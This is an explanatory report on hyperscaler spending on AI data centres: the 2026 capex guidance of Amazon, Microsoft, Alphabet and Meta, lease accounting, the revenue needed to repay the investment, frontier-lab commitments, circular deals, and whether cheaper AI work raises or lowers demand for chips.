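# Will hyperscaler spending on AI data centres slow, and would that leave surplus accelerators?

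## What the large cloud companies are buying, and what would count as a slowdown or a surplus

AI systems run on accelerators, chips built to do the enormous amount of simple arithmetic needed to train and use an AI model. Data centres, large buildings with heavy power and cooling, hold thousands of accelerators, and a handful of companies pay for a large share of these chips. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the 2026 spending plans of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (the parent of Google) and Meta at $720 to $740 billion, nearly three times what the four spent in 2024. A slowdown in that spending would not necessarily leave a surplus, meaning more accelerators than buyers want at current prices. For example, a shortage of electricity could hold spending down while customers are still waiting for chips. A surplus could also build up while spending is still setting records.

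Four kinds of company matter here. Hyperscalers run the largest cloud data centres; the term covers the four just named, and some analysts add Oracle. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda, are younger companies that mainly rent out accelerators. Frontier labs, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, train the most capable AI models and rent much of their computing from hyperscalers and neoclouds. Chip makers, above all Nvidia, supply the accelerators. These groups overlap. Google, Amazon and Microsoft also design their own accelerators, and Google now sells its chips, called TPUs, to outside customers as complete systems. Hyperscalers also rent computing from others. Alphabet told investors in July that it was renting more expensive cloud capacity from other companies to get around its own shortage, according to S&P Global (2026).

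### From a budget to a running chip

Alphabet usually commits money long before it spends it. A purchase commitment is a binding promise to buy goods or capacity later, and it does not yet count as capital expenditure. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet had $924 billion of these commitments, plus $152 billion of leases that had not started and other obligations. Some of the commitments run past 2031 (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*), and they cover energy and other supplies as well as chips.

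When the equipment arrives and Alphabet pays for it, the spending becomes capital expenditure, or capex, which is money spent on assets that last more than a year. In the third quarter, about 65% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking gear, and 35% on data centres. Accelerators account for only part of the 65%, since servers also contain ordinary processors, memory and storage. In July, Alphabet had described its plans as 60% servers and 40% data centres and networking. Because the July split grouped networking with data centres instead of servers, the change from 60% to 65% is not evidence of a shift towards chips.

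A delivered rack of accelerators earns nothing until technicians connect it to power, cooling and the network. Microsoft's staff call this interval "dock-to-live" time. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, said in Microsoft's *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) that the company had cut this time by about 20% in one quarter for its newest Nvidia machines in its biggest regions. Once the rack is running, it serves paying customers or the owner's products, and the owner starts recording depreciation, the yearly accounting charge that spreads an asset's cost over its expected useful life.

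Because depreciation spreads the cost of equipment over several years, a spending boom lowers reported profit only gradually. In the third quarter, Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on property and equipment but recorded only $8.4 billion of depreciation (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). Free cash flow, which is cash from operations minus capital expenditure, subtracts the full $51.4 billion immediately. It can therefore be negative in a quarter with a large profit, as Alphabet's was.

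A cloud company's backlog is the revenue that customers have contracted for but the company has not yet delivered (accountants call it "remaining performance obligations"). Microsoft's backlog was $677 billion at the end of September, and it expects to book roughly 30% of that as revenue within a year. One company's backlog is often another's purchase commitment. For example, *Microsoft's cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026) reports that Anthropic has promised Microsoft at least $44.9 billion for computing between November 2026 and May 2033, regardless of how much Anthropic uses. Microsoft may in turn commit to buying chips because of that promise. Anyone who adds up backlogs and commitments across the industry will therefore count some of the same demand two or three times.

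### The spending record

The four companies together spent roughly $150 billion in 2023 and about $250 billion in 2024. In the autumn of 2025, Alphabet expected to spend $91 to $93 billion that year (The Star, *Alphabet hikes capex again after earnings beat on strong ad, cloud demand*, 2025) and Amazon about $125 billion (CRN, *Amazon Q3 Results*, 2025). With around $70 billion at Meta and somewhat under $120 billion at Microsoft, the total for 2025 comes to a little over $400 billion. Spending then grew faster, and in the third quarter of 2026 alone the four spent over $210 billion, up 22% on the previous quarter and 84% on a year earlier.

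The companies also raised their plans as the year went on. Fitzgerald collected their guidance from three rounds of results, in billions of dollars:

| Company | January 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (Fitzgerald's estimate) | 175 | 170 |
| Sum | about 630–660 | 720–745 | 720–740 |

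Analysts had expected Alphabet to spend about $115 to $120 billion in 2026, but its initial guidance was about $60 billion higher, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Alphabet’s 2026 capex forecast soars* (2026).

Microsoft's capital-expenditure guidance fell by $20 billion, from $190 billion, without any announced decision to buy less. In July the company lengthened the period over which it writes off buildings from 15 years to 25. Under accounting rules, this moves many future data-centre leases into a category that does not count as capital expenditure. Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, told analysts on Microsoft's July call that investment expectations for 2026 were otherwise unchanged. The last $5 billion of the reduction came in October, because outside suppliers were delivering capacity late.

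### Why published totals disagree

Leases cause much of the confusion. A finance lease is a long rental that accountants treat as a purchase on credit, while an operating lease is an ordinary rental and is not counted as capital expenditure. Microsoft counts the full principal value of a finance lease on the day the lease begins. Finance leases made up $7.4 billion of its $45.2 billion in the third quarter, and it paid $39.4 billion in cash for property and equipment. Meta (2026) instead counts the principal payments on its finance leases, so two companies could rent identical buildings and report quite different spending. The totals also exclude leases that have not yet started. At the end of June, Microsoft had signed $329.1 billion of these, mainly for data centres, according to techstock01's *Microsoft*, which cites the company's annual report.

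Amazon's spending also covers its shopping and delivery business. Its cloud arm, AWS, accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion that Amazon spent in the third quarter, or 65%. When Amazon first announced its plan for 2026, it listed robotics and low-orbit satellites alongside AI and chips as reasons for the spending. The $220 billion is clearly not all for AI, but the AI share is hard to estimate because AWS also buys plenty of equipment for ordinary computing.

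These mismatches can create an apparent slowdown. The four companies had spent over $515 billion by the end of September, so their guidance leaves at most $205 to $225 billion for the fourth quarter, about the same as the third. Yet Alphabet needs to spend $63 to $73 billion to meet its plan, Meta needs to spend $49 to $59 billion, and Microsoft expects to spend more than $50 billion, all well above the previous quarter. The four would stay within the guidance only if Amazon's spending fell from $79 billion to about $43 billion. Part of that gap is probably because Amazon's guidance covers cash spending, whereas Fitzgerald's quarterly figure includes finance leases. Amazon may also spend more than its guidance.

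The remaining differences between spending totals come from the periods and companies they cover. Microsoft spent over $145 billion in the financial year that ended in June 2026, but expects to spend $170 billion in the calendar year. Totals that include Oracle, or Chinese firms such as Alibaba and Tencent, are larger than the four-company figure. Adding neoclouds raises the total further, and may count the same machines twice where a hyperscaler leases them from a neocloud.

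### Slower growth, level spending and an outright fall

People use "slowdown" for three different events. Spending can keep rising at a lower rate, it can stay level, or it can fall.

The four companies' spending is on course to grow by about 80% in 2026, to around $730 billion. Fitzgerald thinks it will likely reach a trillion dollars in 2027, which would be growth of about 37%. Even this bullish forecast is therefore the mildest kind of slowdown, in which growth slows but chip makers still ship more than ever. Spending $730 billion again in 2027 would mean no growth, a problem for any supplier that has built factories expecting more. Anything below $730 billion would be a fall. A headline about "slowing AI investment" could describe any of these three cases, which have very different consequences for chip orders.

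Capital expenditure is also an imperfect measure of how much equipment a company installs. Microsoft is paying higher prices for memory and storage, and to that extent a rise in its spending overstates the rise in equipment installed. If component prices fell, a hyperscaler could spend less and install just as much.

### Unsold, idle and unprofitable chips

A surplus means more usable accelerators than buyers want at the current price. It can appear in three places.

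One place a surplus could appear is in the inventories of chip makers, distributors or server builders, as accelerators they cannot sell. Inventory figures are the obvious thing to watch, but they are easy to misread because stock built ahead of sales looks the same on a balance sheet as stock that won't sell. The difference becomes clear only in later quarters, when sales either follow or don't. For example, Alphabet's inventory rose from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion at the end of September 2026. Alphabet attributed the increase to its sales of TPU systems, which were already contributing to revenue growth.

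A surplus could also appear in data centres, as installed accelerators that stand idle because there isn't enough work for them. Some idleness is normal even in a shortage. In the same quarter that Hood said demand exceeded supply, Microsoft's engineers found underused capacity among its ordinary processors and sold it. Accelerators waiting in a warehouse for a power connection can't be used yet, so they are a sign of a construction bottleneck rather than a lack of customers.

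The surplus that is hardest to see is one in which every machine is busy but rents for less than it costs to own, because no data centres go dark. To use invented numbers, suppose an accelerator, with its share of the server and the building, costs $40,000, lasts four years and is rented 80% of the time. The owner must collect $1.43 for each of about 28,000 rented hours to recover the purchase, plus, say, 50 cents for electricity and upkeep, or $1.93 in all. If competition pushes the rent down to $1.50, the owner loses money on the investment but would lose more by switching off, because each rented hour still brings in a dollar more than it costs to run. The owner stops only when the rent falls below 50 cents, the shutdown price. Between 50 cents and $1.93, the chips stay on the market and whoever paid for them bears the loss.

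### Why the stock grows even when spending does not

Capital expenditure is a flow, an amount per year. How much customers can rent depends on the stock, which is all the machines bought so far that still run. The stock shrinks only when more machines are retired in a year than are added.

After several years of steep growth, retirements are small, because the machines now reaching old age date from years when the companies bought far fewer. Take the four companies' spending as a crude stand-in for machines, at $150 billion, $250 billion, $400 billion and $730 billion for 2023 to 2026, and suppose that everything runs for exactly four years. The stock, in billions of dollars at purchase price, then develops as follows:

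| End of year | Spending stays at 730 a year | Spending halves to 365 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1,530 | 1,530 |
| 2027 | 2,110 | 1,745 |
| 2028 | 2,590 | 1,860 |
| 2029 | 2,920 | 1,825 |
| 2030 | 2,920 | 1,460 |

If spending stays level, the stock rises by 38% in the first year and almost doubles before it settles. Even if spending halves immediately, the stock grows for two more years and doesn't fall below its starting point until 2030. The companies would have to cut spending by about 80% to shrink the stock in 2027.

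The example is rough. Buildings last more than four years, and many accelerators may too, so the growth would continue for longer. The example also ignores improvements in chips, so if a new accelerator does more work per dollar than the one it replaces, computing capacity grows faster than the table shows.

The companies' accounts also show their property and equipment growing. At Alphabet's third-quarter rate of depreciation, capital expenditure would have to fall by more than four-fifths before the book value of its property and equipment stopped rising, although the spending needed to keep book value from falling will increase as recent purchases start to depreciate. Microsoft's property and equipment, after depreciation, grew from $205 billion to $313 billion in the year to June 2026, according to the Chinese columnist 智远同学 (2026) in *微软，开始收租了*. Directions on Microsoft (2026) reports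 that the company added a gigawatt of data-centre capacity in the last quarter of that year and doubled its total in two years.

A slowdown would therefore do little in its first year or two to relieve a surplus. By the table's figures, if spending stayed level, demand for machines would have to be 38% higher at the end of 2027 than a year earlier to keep rents from falling. Even if the hyperscalers had cut their budgets in half, demand would have to be 14% higher.

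## Whether AI revenue can repay the spending

The most direct reason for hyperscalers to cut their budgets would be that customers pay too little for AI services. A rough estimate of the revenue required needs only the size of the investment, the life of the equipment and the return that investors expect.

### What one year of purchases has to earn

The calculation works like a mortgage. Someone who puts up a sum today wants equal yearly payments that return the money, with interest, by the time the asset wears out. If r is the required yearly return and n is the asset's life in years:

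Annual charge = investment × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

If the four companies spend $730 billion in 2026, the middle of their plans, those purchases would have to bring in about $278 billion a year to give investors a 10% annual return. This assumes that 65% of the money goes on servers that last six years, 35% goes on buildings that last twenty, and running costs such as power and staff take half of revenue (a 50% margin before capital costs). The other half of revenue would have to cover $109 billion a year for the servers and $30 billion for the buildings, or $139 billion together.

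The 65/35 split and the six-year life are Alphabet's figures for the third quarter. Alphabet writes off its data centres over anything from seven to 40 years, so twenty is a guess at the middle. Microsoft's mix looks similar: Amy Hood said on Microsoft's July call that roughly two-thirds of its spending went on short-lived assets, mainly processors and accelerators. The 10% return and the 50% margin are assumptions, and the answer depends heavily on them. Changing one assumption at a time gives these figures, in billions of dollars a year:

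| Assumption | Annual charge | Revenue needed |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 139 | 278 |
| Investors accept 5% | 114 | 228 |
| Investors want 15% | 166 | 332 |
| Servers last four years | 180 | 359 |
| Servers earn 15% less each year | 181 in the first year | 361 in the first year |
| Margin of 74% before capital costs | 139 | 188 |
| Amazon's spending outside AWS left out | 124 | 249 |

The 74% margin comes from the earlier rental example, in which running costs took 50 cents of a $1.93 rent. It suits a company that rents out bare machines. A full cloud service also needs salespeople, support staff and software engineers, so 50% seems a safer starting point. The base case is also optimistic in assuming that a server earns as much in its sixth year as in its first.

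Not all of the $730 billion is for AI, even without the roughly $77 billion that Amazon spends outside AWS. But equipment for ordinary computing has to pay for itself too, so the full $278 billion should be compared with all the new revenue that the purchases bring in, whether or not a company labels it AI. Sales that the companies already had in 2025 don't count, because they are needed to pay for older machines. If an AI answer replaces a page of search advertisements, only the difference in revenue between the two is new.

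### What the clouds and the labs are taking in

Cloud revenue is growing very fast. Google Cloud's revenue rose 103% from a year earlier to $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to the business reporter 罗 (2026), in *Alphabet盘后跌超9% ，三季度营收利润不及预期*. It had grown 82% in the second quarter, Alphabet's chief executive said (Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*). Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026) reports that revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, rose 48% to $33.2 billion. Microsoft expects growth of 49% to 50% this quarter. Amazon believes AWS can grow more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028.

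These companies also turn customers away. "We still have demand that exceeds supply," Hood said in October, as quoted in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026). Microsoft quickly sold the spare capacity its engineers found in the spring, which supports her claim. But a shortage at today's prices doesn't prove that those prices cover the cost of the machines, or that customers could keep paying them.

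Alphabet and Microsoft plan to spend about $370 billion between them in 2026, which by the formula above has to bring in $141 billion a year. Google Cloud and Azure together take in revenue at a rate of $255 billion a year, up $105 billion, or 70%, from a year earlier. If customers take about a year to fill the capacity bought in 2026, the two clouds need to add $141 billion over the next year, which is growth of 55%. So growth can slow a little without spoiling the return. If it fell to about 36%, the companies would get their money back over the life of the equipment but earn nothing on it.

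This test overstates the return on the new machines in some respects. Cloud revenue includes office software at Google and ordinary computing at both companies, and some of that growth would have happened without the new machines. Part of the revenue also comes from capacity the two companies rent from others, and that rent is an extra cost. On the other hand, the test doesn't count what the machines contribute to search, advertising or Microsoft's Copilot assistant, all of which run on them. It is hard to say whether the test overstates or understates the return overall.

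Current profits are a weaker guide to the return than they seem, because they do not yet include all the depreciation on new equipment. Google Cloud made an operating profit of $11.1 billion, a margin of 36% after depreciation. But on the lives assumed here, depreciation on Alphabet's 2026 purchases alone will be about $6.3 billion a quarter once they are all running, compared with $8.4 billion now for everything it owns. The gross margin of Microsoft's cloud business has already fallen, from 71% in the autumn of 2024 to 68% a year later, according to Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q1*, and it was 65% by June 2026. Hood attributed the latest fall partly to AI infrastructure and partly to Azure's growing share of sales.

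Much of the cloud providers' growth comes from the frontier labs, whose sales have grown even faster. Anthropic told investors that its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*). That was 45% more than in the second quarter and about twelve times as much as a year earlier (Wheatley, 2026, *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B*). By the end of October its run rate, which projects recent sales over a full year, had reached $81 billion, up $10 billion in a month. It had 11,900 customers paying more than $100,000 a year (both from the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体, 2026, *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元*).

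Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, found in Microsoft's quarterly filing that OpenAI brought the company $10 billion in the third quarter, about 11% of its revenue. In the financial year to June, OpenAI brought in $24.1 billion, including payments under a revenue-sharing agreement.

As with backlogs, adding the labs' revenue to the clouds' would count some of the same money twice. The owners of the machines have to collect the $278 billion. The labs must collect more than they pass on, because they also have to pay researchers and other staff.

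### Weak points in the order books

Microsoft's backlog stopped growing in the third quarter. It was $677 billion at the end of September, compared with $678 billion in June, and analysts had expected about $706 billion. Commercial bookings, the value of contracts signed in the quarter, fell 12% from a year earlier. But they had risen 112% in the same quarter of 2025, so they were still about 87% higher than in 2024. Even with a flat backlog, Microsoft signed enough new contracts to replace the work it delivered. The company expects to deliver around $200 billion of its backlog within a year, so it needs roughly $50 billion of new contracts a quarter to keep the backlog level.

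The backlog's dependence on one customer is more worrying. The total rose by $285 billion, or 73%, in the year to September, according to Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* results. Most of that increase came from OpenAI's October 2025 commitment to buy $250 billion of Azure services. From the next quarter, both sides of the yearly comparison will include that commitment, so the growth rate will probably drop to single digits unless Microsoft signs another very large contract.

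Microsoft doesn't publish OpenAI's share of its backlog, but its July figures imply a minimum. The backlog grew 84% in the year to June, or 25% excluding OpenAI. The entire backlog was $368 billion a year earlier, so even if none of that was OpenAI's, 25% growth would bring other customers' share to only $460 billion of the $678 billion. OpenAI therefore accounted for at least $218 billion, about a third. If the total already includes Anthropic's commitment of at least $44.9 billion, the two labs account for nearly 40%.

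Microsoft's current revenue is much less concentrated. Nearly 90% of its cloud revenue in the last financial year came from customers other than frontier labs, and Hood said those customers accounted for all of the backlog's growth in the June quarter. But much of that revenue comes from email, office software and ordinary computing. *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) reports an analysis of company filings that attributes around 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue to OpenAI.

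OpenAI matters even more to Microsoft's growth. Its payments averaged $6 billion a quarter in the last financial year, so if they rose steadily, the latest quarter's $10 billion was at least $4 billion more than a year before. Microsoft's total revenue rose by $14.6 billion over the same period, so OpenAI probably accounted for more than a quarter of the increase.

Satya Nadella seems to dislike relying on a few large customers, though at least a third of Microsoft's backlog comes from one lab. *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that he told analysts in October that having "four customers who buy a lot of capacity" could produce a few quarters of growth but was "not a business". He added that Microsoft would take large orders only at the right price, so the flat backlog may partly reflect deals it refused. The broader business he wants is growing. The number of Copilot customers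 paying by usage rose more than 75% in the quarter, and daily users of Copilot rose nearly 50%. Microsoft gave no dollar figure for either, so it is hard to tell how soon they could matter next to OpenAI's $10 billion.

Alphabet's weak point is Google search, its oldest business. Search revenue grew 19% in the first quarter, 17% in the second and 12% in the third, when analysts had expected 15%. Investors worry that people who get answers from AI will click on fewer advertisements. If growth had stayed at 17%, third-quarter search revenue would have been about $2.8 billion higher. The cloud business more than made up for that shortfall by adding $15.6 billion, but a dollar of cloud growth probably needs far more new equipment than a dollar of search growth. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% the day after the results, wiping out about $500 billion of market value.

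### When a supplier funds its own customer

In a circular deal, a supplier invests in or lends to a customer, which spends the money on the supplier's products. Suppose a cloud company buys $10 billion of new shares in a lab, and the lab uses the money to rent the company's machines. The cloud company reports $10 billion of revenue and, at a 50% margin, $5 billion of profit before capital costs. But it has paid $10 billion for the shares and $5 billion in running costs, and received $10 billion back, so it has $5 billion less cash. In return, it holds shares whose value depends on whether the lab finds customers of its own.

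The best-known case is Microsoft and OpenAI. Their agreement of October 2025 gave Microsoft a 27% stake valued at $135 billion, alongside the $250 billion Azure commitment, according to the financial news site Parameter. Microsoft also gives OpenAI time to pay. In *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*, Prior (2026) found from the annual filing that OpenAI still owed Microsoft $6.0 billion at the end of June for services already billed or delivered, a quarter of the year's revenue from the lab. Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft also all own part of Anthropic and sell it computing.

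When a supplier invests in an AI lab that buys computing from it, the deal overstates demand only if the lab could not have paid without the supplier's money. If the lab's own sales cover the bill, the investment only changes who owns the lab. Comparing what the lab earns from outsiders with what it spends can show which is the case.

Anthropic currently does well on this test. Its operating loss in the third quarter was $567 million, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's revenue surged 1,127% year over year in Q3 2026* (2026). Its revenue was $16.8 billion, so customers' payments covered about 97% of its operating costs, including computing. Anthropic called the quarter profitable on an adjusted basis, which leaves out some costs. The test is imperfect because some of those customers may be start-ups spending their own investors' money. Still, investors can't be paying for much of the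 computing Anthropic uses today.

There is no equally clear figure for OpenAI. In the third quarter, Microsoft recorded a net gain of $207 million on its investments in OpenAI, compared with a loss of $3.09 billion a year earlier. That figure nets gains against losses, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI covered its costs.

Anthropic has $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, and expects to incur $451.6 billion of this by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). That averages about $108 billion a year, more than the company's current revenue run rate of $81 billion. Suppliers can count their share of these commitments as backlog today, but Anthropic can meet them only with future sales or new money from investors.

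Circular deals also mean that if a lab's sales disappoint, its supplier loses orders at the same time as its stake in the lab loses value. These holdings already move profits by billions of dollars. Microsoft gained $3.2 billion on its stake in Anthropic in the June quarter, and Alphabet lost $8.7 billion on its portfolio of shareholdings in the third quarter.

### Why the companies spend before the returns arrive

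The companies reply that waiting would cost more. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, called AI a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity. In remarks that Fitzgerald quotes, he conceded that it would be more convenient to spread the investment over 25 years, but said the opportunity isn't arriving at that speed.

The standard theory behind this is the newsvendor problem, named after a seller who must decide how many papers to stock before knowing how many people will want one. Let c be the cost of having one machine too many and k the cost of having one too few. The company should keep adding machines until the chance of running short has fallen to c / (c + k). If being one machine short costs three times as much as having one to spare, that chance is one in four, so a sensible company would plan to end up with spare capacity three times out of four.

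Under the annual charge formula, building too early loses about 23% of a server's price for each year it stands idle, and about 12% of a building's price for each year it stands empty. Building too late can lose a customer for many years, along with whatever else that customer would have bought. Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft all report that customers who run AI in their clouds also buy more ordinary computing, according to S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (2026). Alphabet could also lose its search business to another company's AI. The cost of being late (k) is therefore plausibly several times the cost of being early (c).

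Asked about overbuilding, Hood said that if demand changed, "you just slow down". Most of Microsoft's spending is on processors and accelerators with fairly short lead times. A company can put up buildings first, since they cost less to leave unused than the machines do, and install the machines later. Purchase commitments, such as Alphabet's $924 billion, limit that flexibility. Nadella told analysts that "all of us" were reading about 1873, the year an American railway boom ended in a financial panic.

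The argument is flawed because much of the revenue a company loses by falling behind goes to its rivals. If a customer leaves Microsoft for Google, Microsoft loses the revenue but the industry doesn't. If customers need 100 units of computing next year and four companies each build 35 in the hope of winning a larger share, together they will have built 40 too many, even though each may have acted sensibly. The competitive motive therefore makes both continued spending and an eventual surplus more likely.

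The companies' second reply is that they can use the machines themselves. S&P Global found in March that analysts couldn't yet connect AI spending to clear returns, but that the companies were seeing benefits inside their own businesses. Amazon said shoppers who use Rufus, its AI shopping agent, are 60% more likely to complete a purchase. That comparison may overstate Rufus's effect, because people who ask detailed questions about a product may already be keener to buy it. Alphabet uses its Gemini models to improve search and YouTube, and AI coding tools to speed up its engineers' work.

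Meta, whose main business is advertising, depends on this reply more than the others do. Its planned spending for 2026 carries an annual charge of about $27 billion. Meta says its Muse agent is very expensive to run today, but it expects to make the agent more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, which would also affect demand for chips. Even then, Meta expects a profit only "once the revenue lines are at scale".

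Research teams at these companies would probably use every spare accelerator. That would keep the machines busy, but the experiments would earn nothing unless they led to something that people pay for.

### What growth would be enough, and who pays if it doesn't come

To repay the 2026 purchases alone, Google Cloud and Azure need to grow by 55% over the next year, as calculated above. If Alphabet and Microsoft raise their spending by 37% in 2027, in line with Fitzgerald's forecast of a trillion dollars for the four companies, the new purchases will require another $193 billion a year in revenue. That would take growth of 49% in the following year, from a much larger base. Revenue has to keep growing by around half each year as long as spending rises at that pace.

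To meet their computing commitments, the labs need to sustain growth for years, though at a slower pace than recently. If Anthropic can afford to spend 60% of its revenue on computing, that revenue would have to average about $180 billion a year to cover the commitments that fall due by the end of 2030. Adding $4 billion to its run rate every month would be enough, compared with the $10 billion it added in October, but adding only $2 billion a month would leave it well short. Anthropic warned in its latest filing that growth may slow sharply (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*). Oracle, which depends heavily on OpenAI, is also counting on sustained growth. It expects revenue to rise from more than $90 billion in the 2027 financial year to more than $225 billion in 2030, or about 36% a year.

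If AI revenue doesn't grow enough, the labs' shareholders lose first. A lab that has promised to pay for computing whether or not it uses it can't cut that cost when sales fall short, so it must raise money on worse terms or renegotiate. Its suppliers lose next. Microsoft could hold OpenAI to its $250 billion contract, but it could collect only what OpenAI is able to pay, and it would have to find other customers for the unpaid capacity, probably at lower prices.

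The hyperscalers could absorb the loss from one bad year of investment. Microsoft's 2026 purchases carry an annual charge of about $32 billion, and it made more than $155 billion in operating income in the last financial year. Even if those purchases earned nothing, which is very unlikely, the loss would be about a fifth of that income. Two or three such years in a row would be much harder to absorb. Neoclouds that borrowed to buy their machines, and their lenders, have far less room for error.

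Chip makers have already been paid for the machines in place, so their loss would come from smaller future orders. Businesses that rent computing would benefit, because they would get the same accelerators at a lower price.

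## Whether more efficient AI reduces the need for chips

Each year, the same AI work, such as answering a question or writing a piece of code, takes less computation. People could therefore use more AI every year while the companies serving them need fewer chips. Whether that happens depends on how much more AI work customers buy when it gets cheaper.

### How fast AI work is getting cheaper

A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes each token using parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and the chip does roughly two arithmetic operations for each parameter used. A smaller model therefore needs less computation, and developers can often train a small model on a large one's answers until it does nearly as well on many tasks. They can also design a large model to use only some of its parameters for each token. Better software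 also makes models cheaper to run. OpenAI said in July 2026 that rewriting the low-level code that runs on its chips had helped cut the cost of serving GPT-5.6 by 20%. Newer chips also do more operations per dollar.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) separates these causes by tracking the price of reaching a fixed test score. It uses open-weight models, which anyone can download and host, because competition between hosts keeps profit margins thin. After allowing for cheaper hardware, the price fell about threefold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) estimates a 3.22-fold annual fall for a test of graduate-level science questions, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.54 to 6.75, and a further fall of about 1.3-fold a year from hardware.

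*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) uses list prices and weekly usage from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from many companies. It finds that the price of a model of given capability, speed and other features fell 71% a year, or about 3.4-fold, between early 2024 and October 2026. *Jevons or DWDM?*, a newsletter article by Divergent Compute, gives a much higher median rate of roughly 50-fold a year across benchmarked tasks. But the price in its own example fell around fivefold a year, from over $20 per million tokens in late 2022 to about six cents in 2026 for the same level of performance.

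None of these rates is likely to be steady. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found long periods of small refinements between rare changes in model design, and much smaller gains for small models than for large ones.

Customers also use much of the efficiency gain to move to better models. The average price that OpenRouter's customers paid per token fell only 17% a year. According to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026), OpenAI cut the price of its cheapest GPT-5.6 model by about 80% in July and the mid-range one by 20%, but did not change the price of the most powerful one. The investor Tunguz points out in *There's not enough AI* that Anthropic launched Fable 5 that same month at $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of its Opus 5.

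### From cheaper work to demand for chips

The price elasticity of demand, written ε, is the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one percent. If ε is the same at every price, customers facing a price p buy

Q = A × p^(−ε)

where A covers everything else that affects demand, such as the number of users and what the models can do. Suppose efficiency makes a unit of AI work g times cheaper, and competition passes the whole saving on to customers. They then buy g^ε times as much work. Each unit takes 1/g as much computation, so the computation demanded changes by a factor of

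g^ε × (1/g) = g^(ε − 1)

If efficiency improves tenfold and the elasticity is 1.3, customers buy 20 times as much work and demand for chips roughly doubles. If the elasticity is 0.7, they buy five times as much and demand for chips halves. The table also shows the effect of one year's progress at the rate Zhang and colleagues measured, assuming costs fell as fast as prices.

| Elasticity | Chip demand after a 3.4-fold improvement | After a tenfold improvement |
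|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.54 times | 0.32 times |
| 0.7 | 0.69 times | 0.50 times |
| 1.0 | unchanged | unchanged |
| 1.1 | 1.13 times | 1.26 times |
| 1.3 | 1.44 times | 2.00 times |

When the elasticity of demand is above one, greater efficiency increases total resource use. Economists call this the Jevons effect, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in the 1860s that Britain burned more coal as its steam engines became more efficient. When the elasticity is below one, extra use offsets only part of the saving. Hull and Sattath (2026) call this partial rebound in *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use*.

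If the saving comes from newer chips instead of better algorithms, total computation grows by a factor of g^ε, and spending on chips changes by a factor of g^(ε − 1). The formula fails if sellers keep some of the saving. If costs fall tenfold but prices only fivefold, even at an elasticity of 1.3 customers buy just 8.1 times as much work, and demand for chips falls by 19%. But a price cut that comes entirely out of the seller's profit always increases the need for chips, because each task takes as much computation as before.

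### What a tenfold improvement would mean for Meta's Muse

Meta, for example, plans to make its Muse agent more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. Eastmoney's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026) attributes the target to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, on the October earnings call. Deutscher's *Meta introduces Muse Ember to power cost-efficient AI agents* (2026) reports that in November Meta introduced Muse Ember, a model for running agents more cheaply.

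If Meta hits the target through better algorithms, Muse will need more computation only if people give it more than ten times as much work. No one has published an elasticity for Muse, so the formula can't predict whether they will. Meta also wants the savings to make Muse profitable, so it may not pass all of them on to users. If it kept the price and usage limits the same and gained no users, it could run Muse on a tenth of the machines.

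That outcome is unlikely for a new product. Meta can add users and let each one do more, and when it announced the target it also raised the low end of its spending plans. But new users who would have joined at today's price are an increase in A, not a response to efficiency. Others may switch from rival agents, which would increase the use of Meta's machines and reduce the use of a competitor's. So even if Muse ends up using more chips, that won't show that efficiency raises demand for chips across the industry.

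### The DeepSeek shock of January 2025

In January 2025, investors suddenly began to worry that more efficient AI would need fewer chips. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had released a model called V3 in December, and on January 20 it released R1, a model that reasons at length before answering. DeepSeek reported that V3's final training run took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, or about $5.6 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. That figure excluded earlier research and experiments, but many people took it as the full cost of catching up with American labs. DeepSeek also charged customers roughly a tenth of what established rivals did.

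Investors reasoned that if a strong model needed so few chips, the large companies had ordered too many. Nvidia's shares fell 17% on January 27, and Wing VC's *Who Makes Money When Inference Gets 10x Cheaper?* puts the loss in market value at $589 billion. Satya Nadella responded that day with "Jevons paradox strikes again," referring to the idea that using a resource more efficiently can increase total demand for it.

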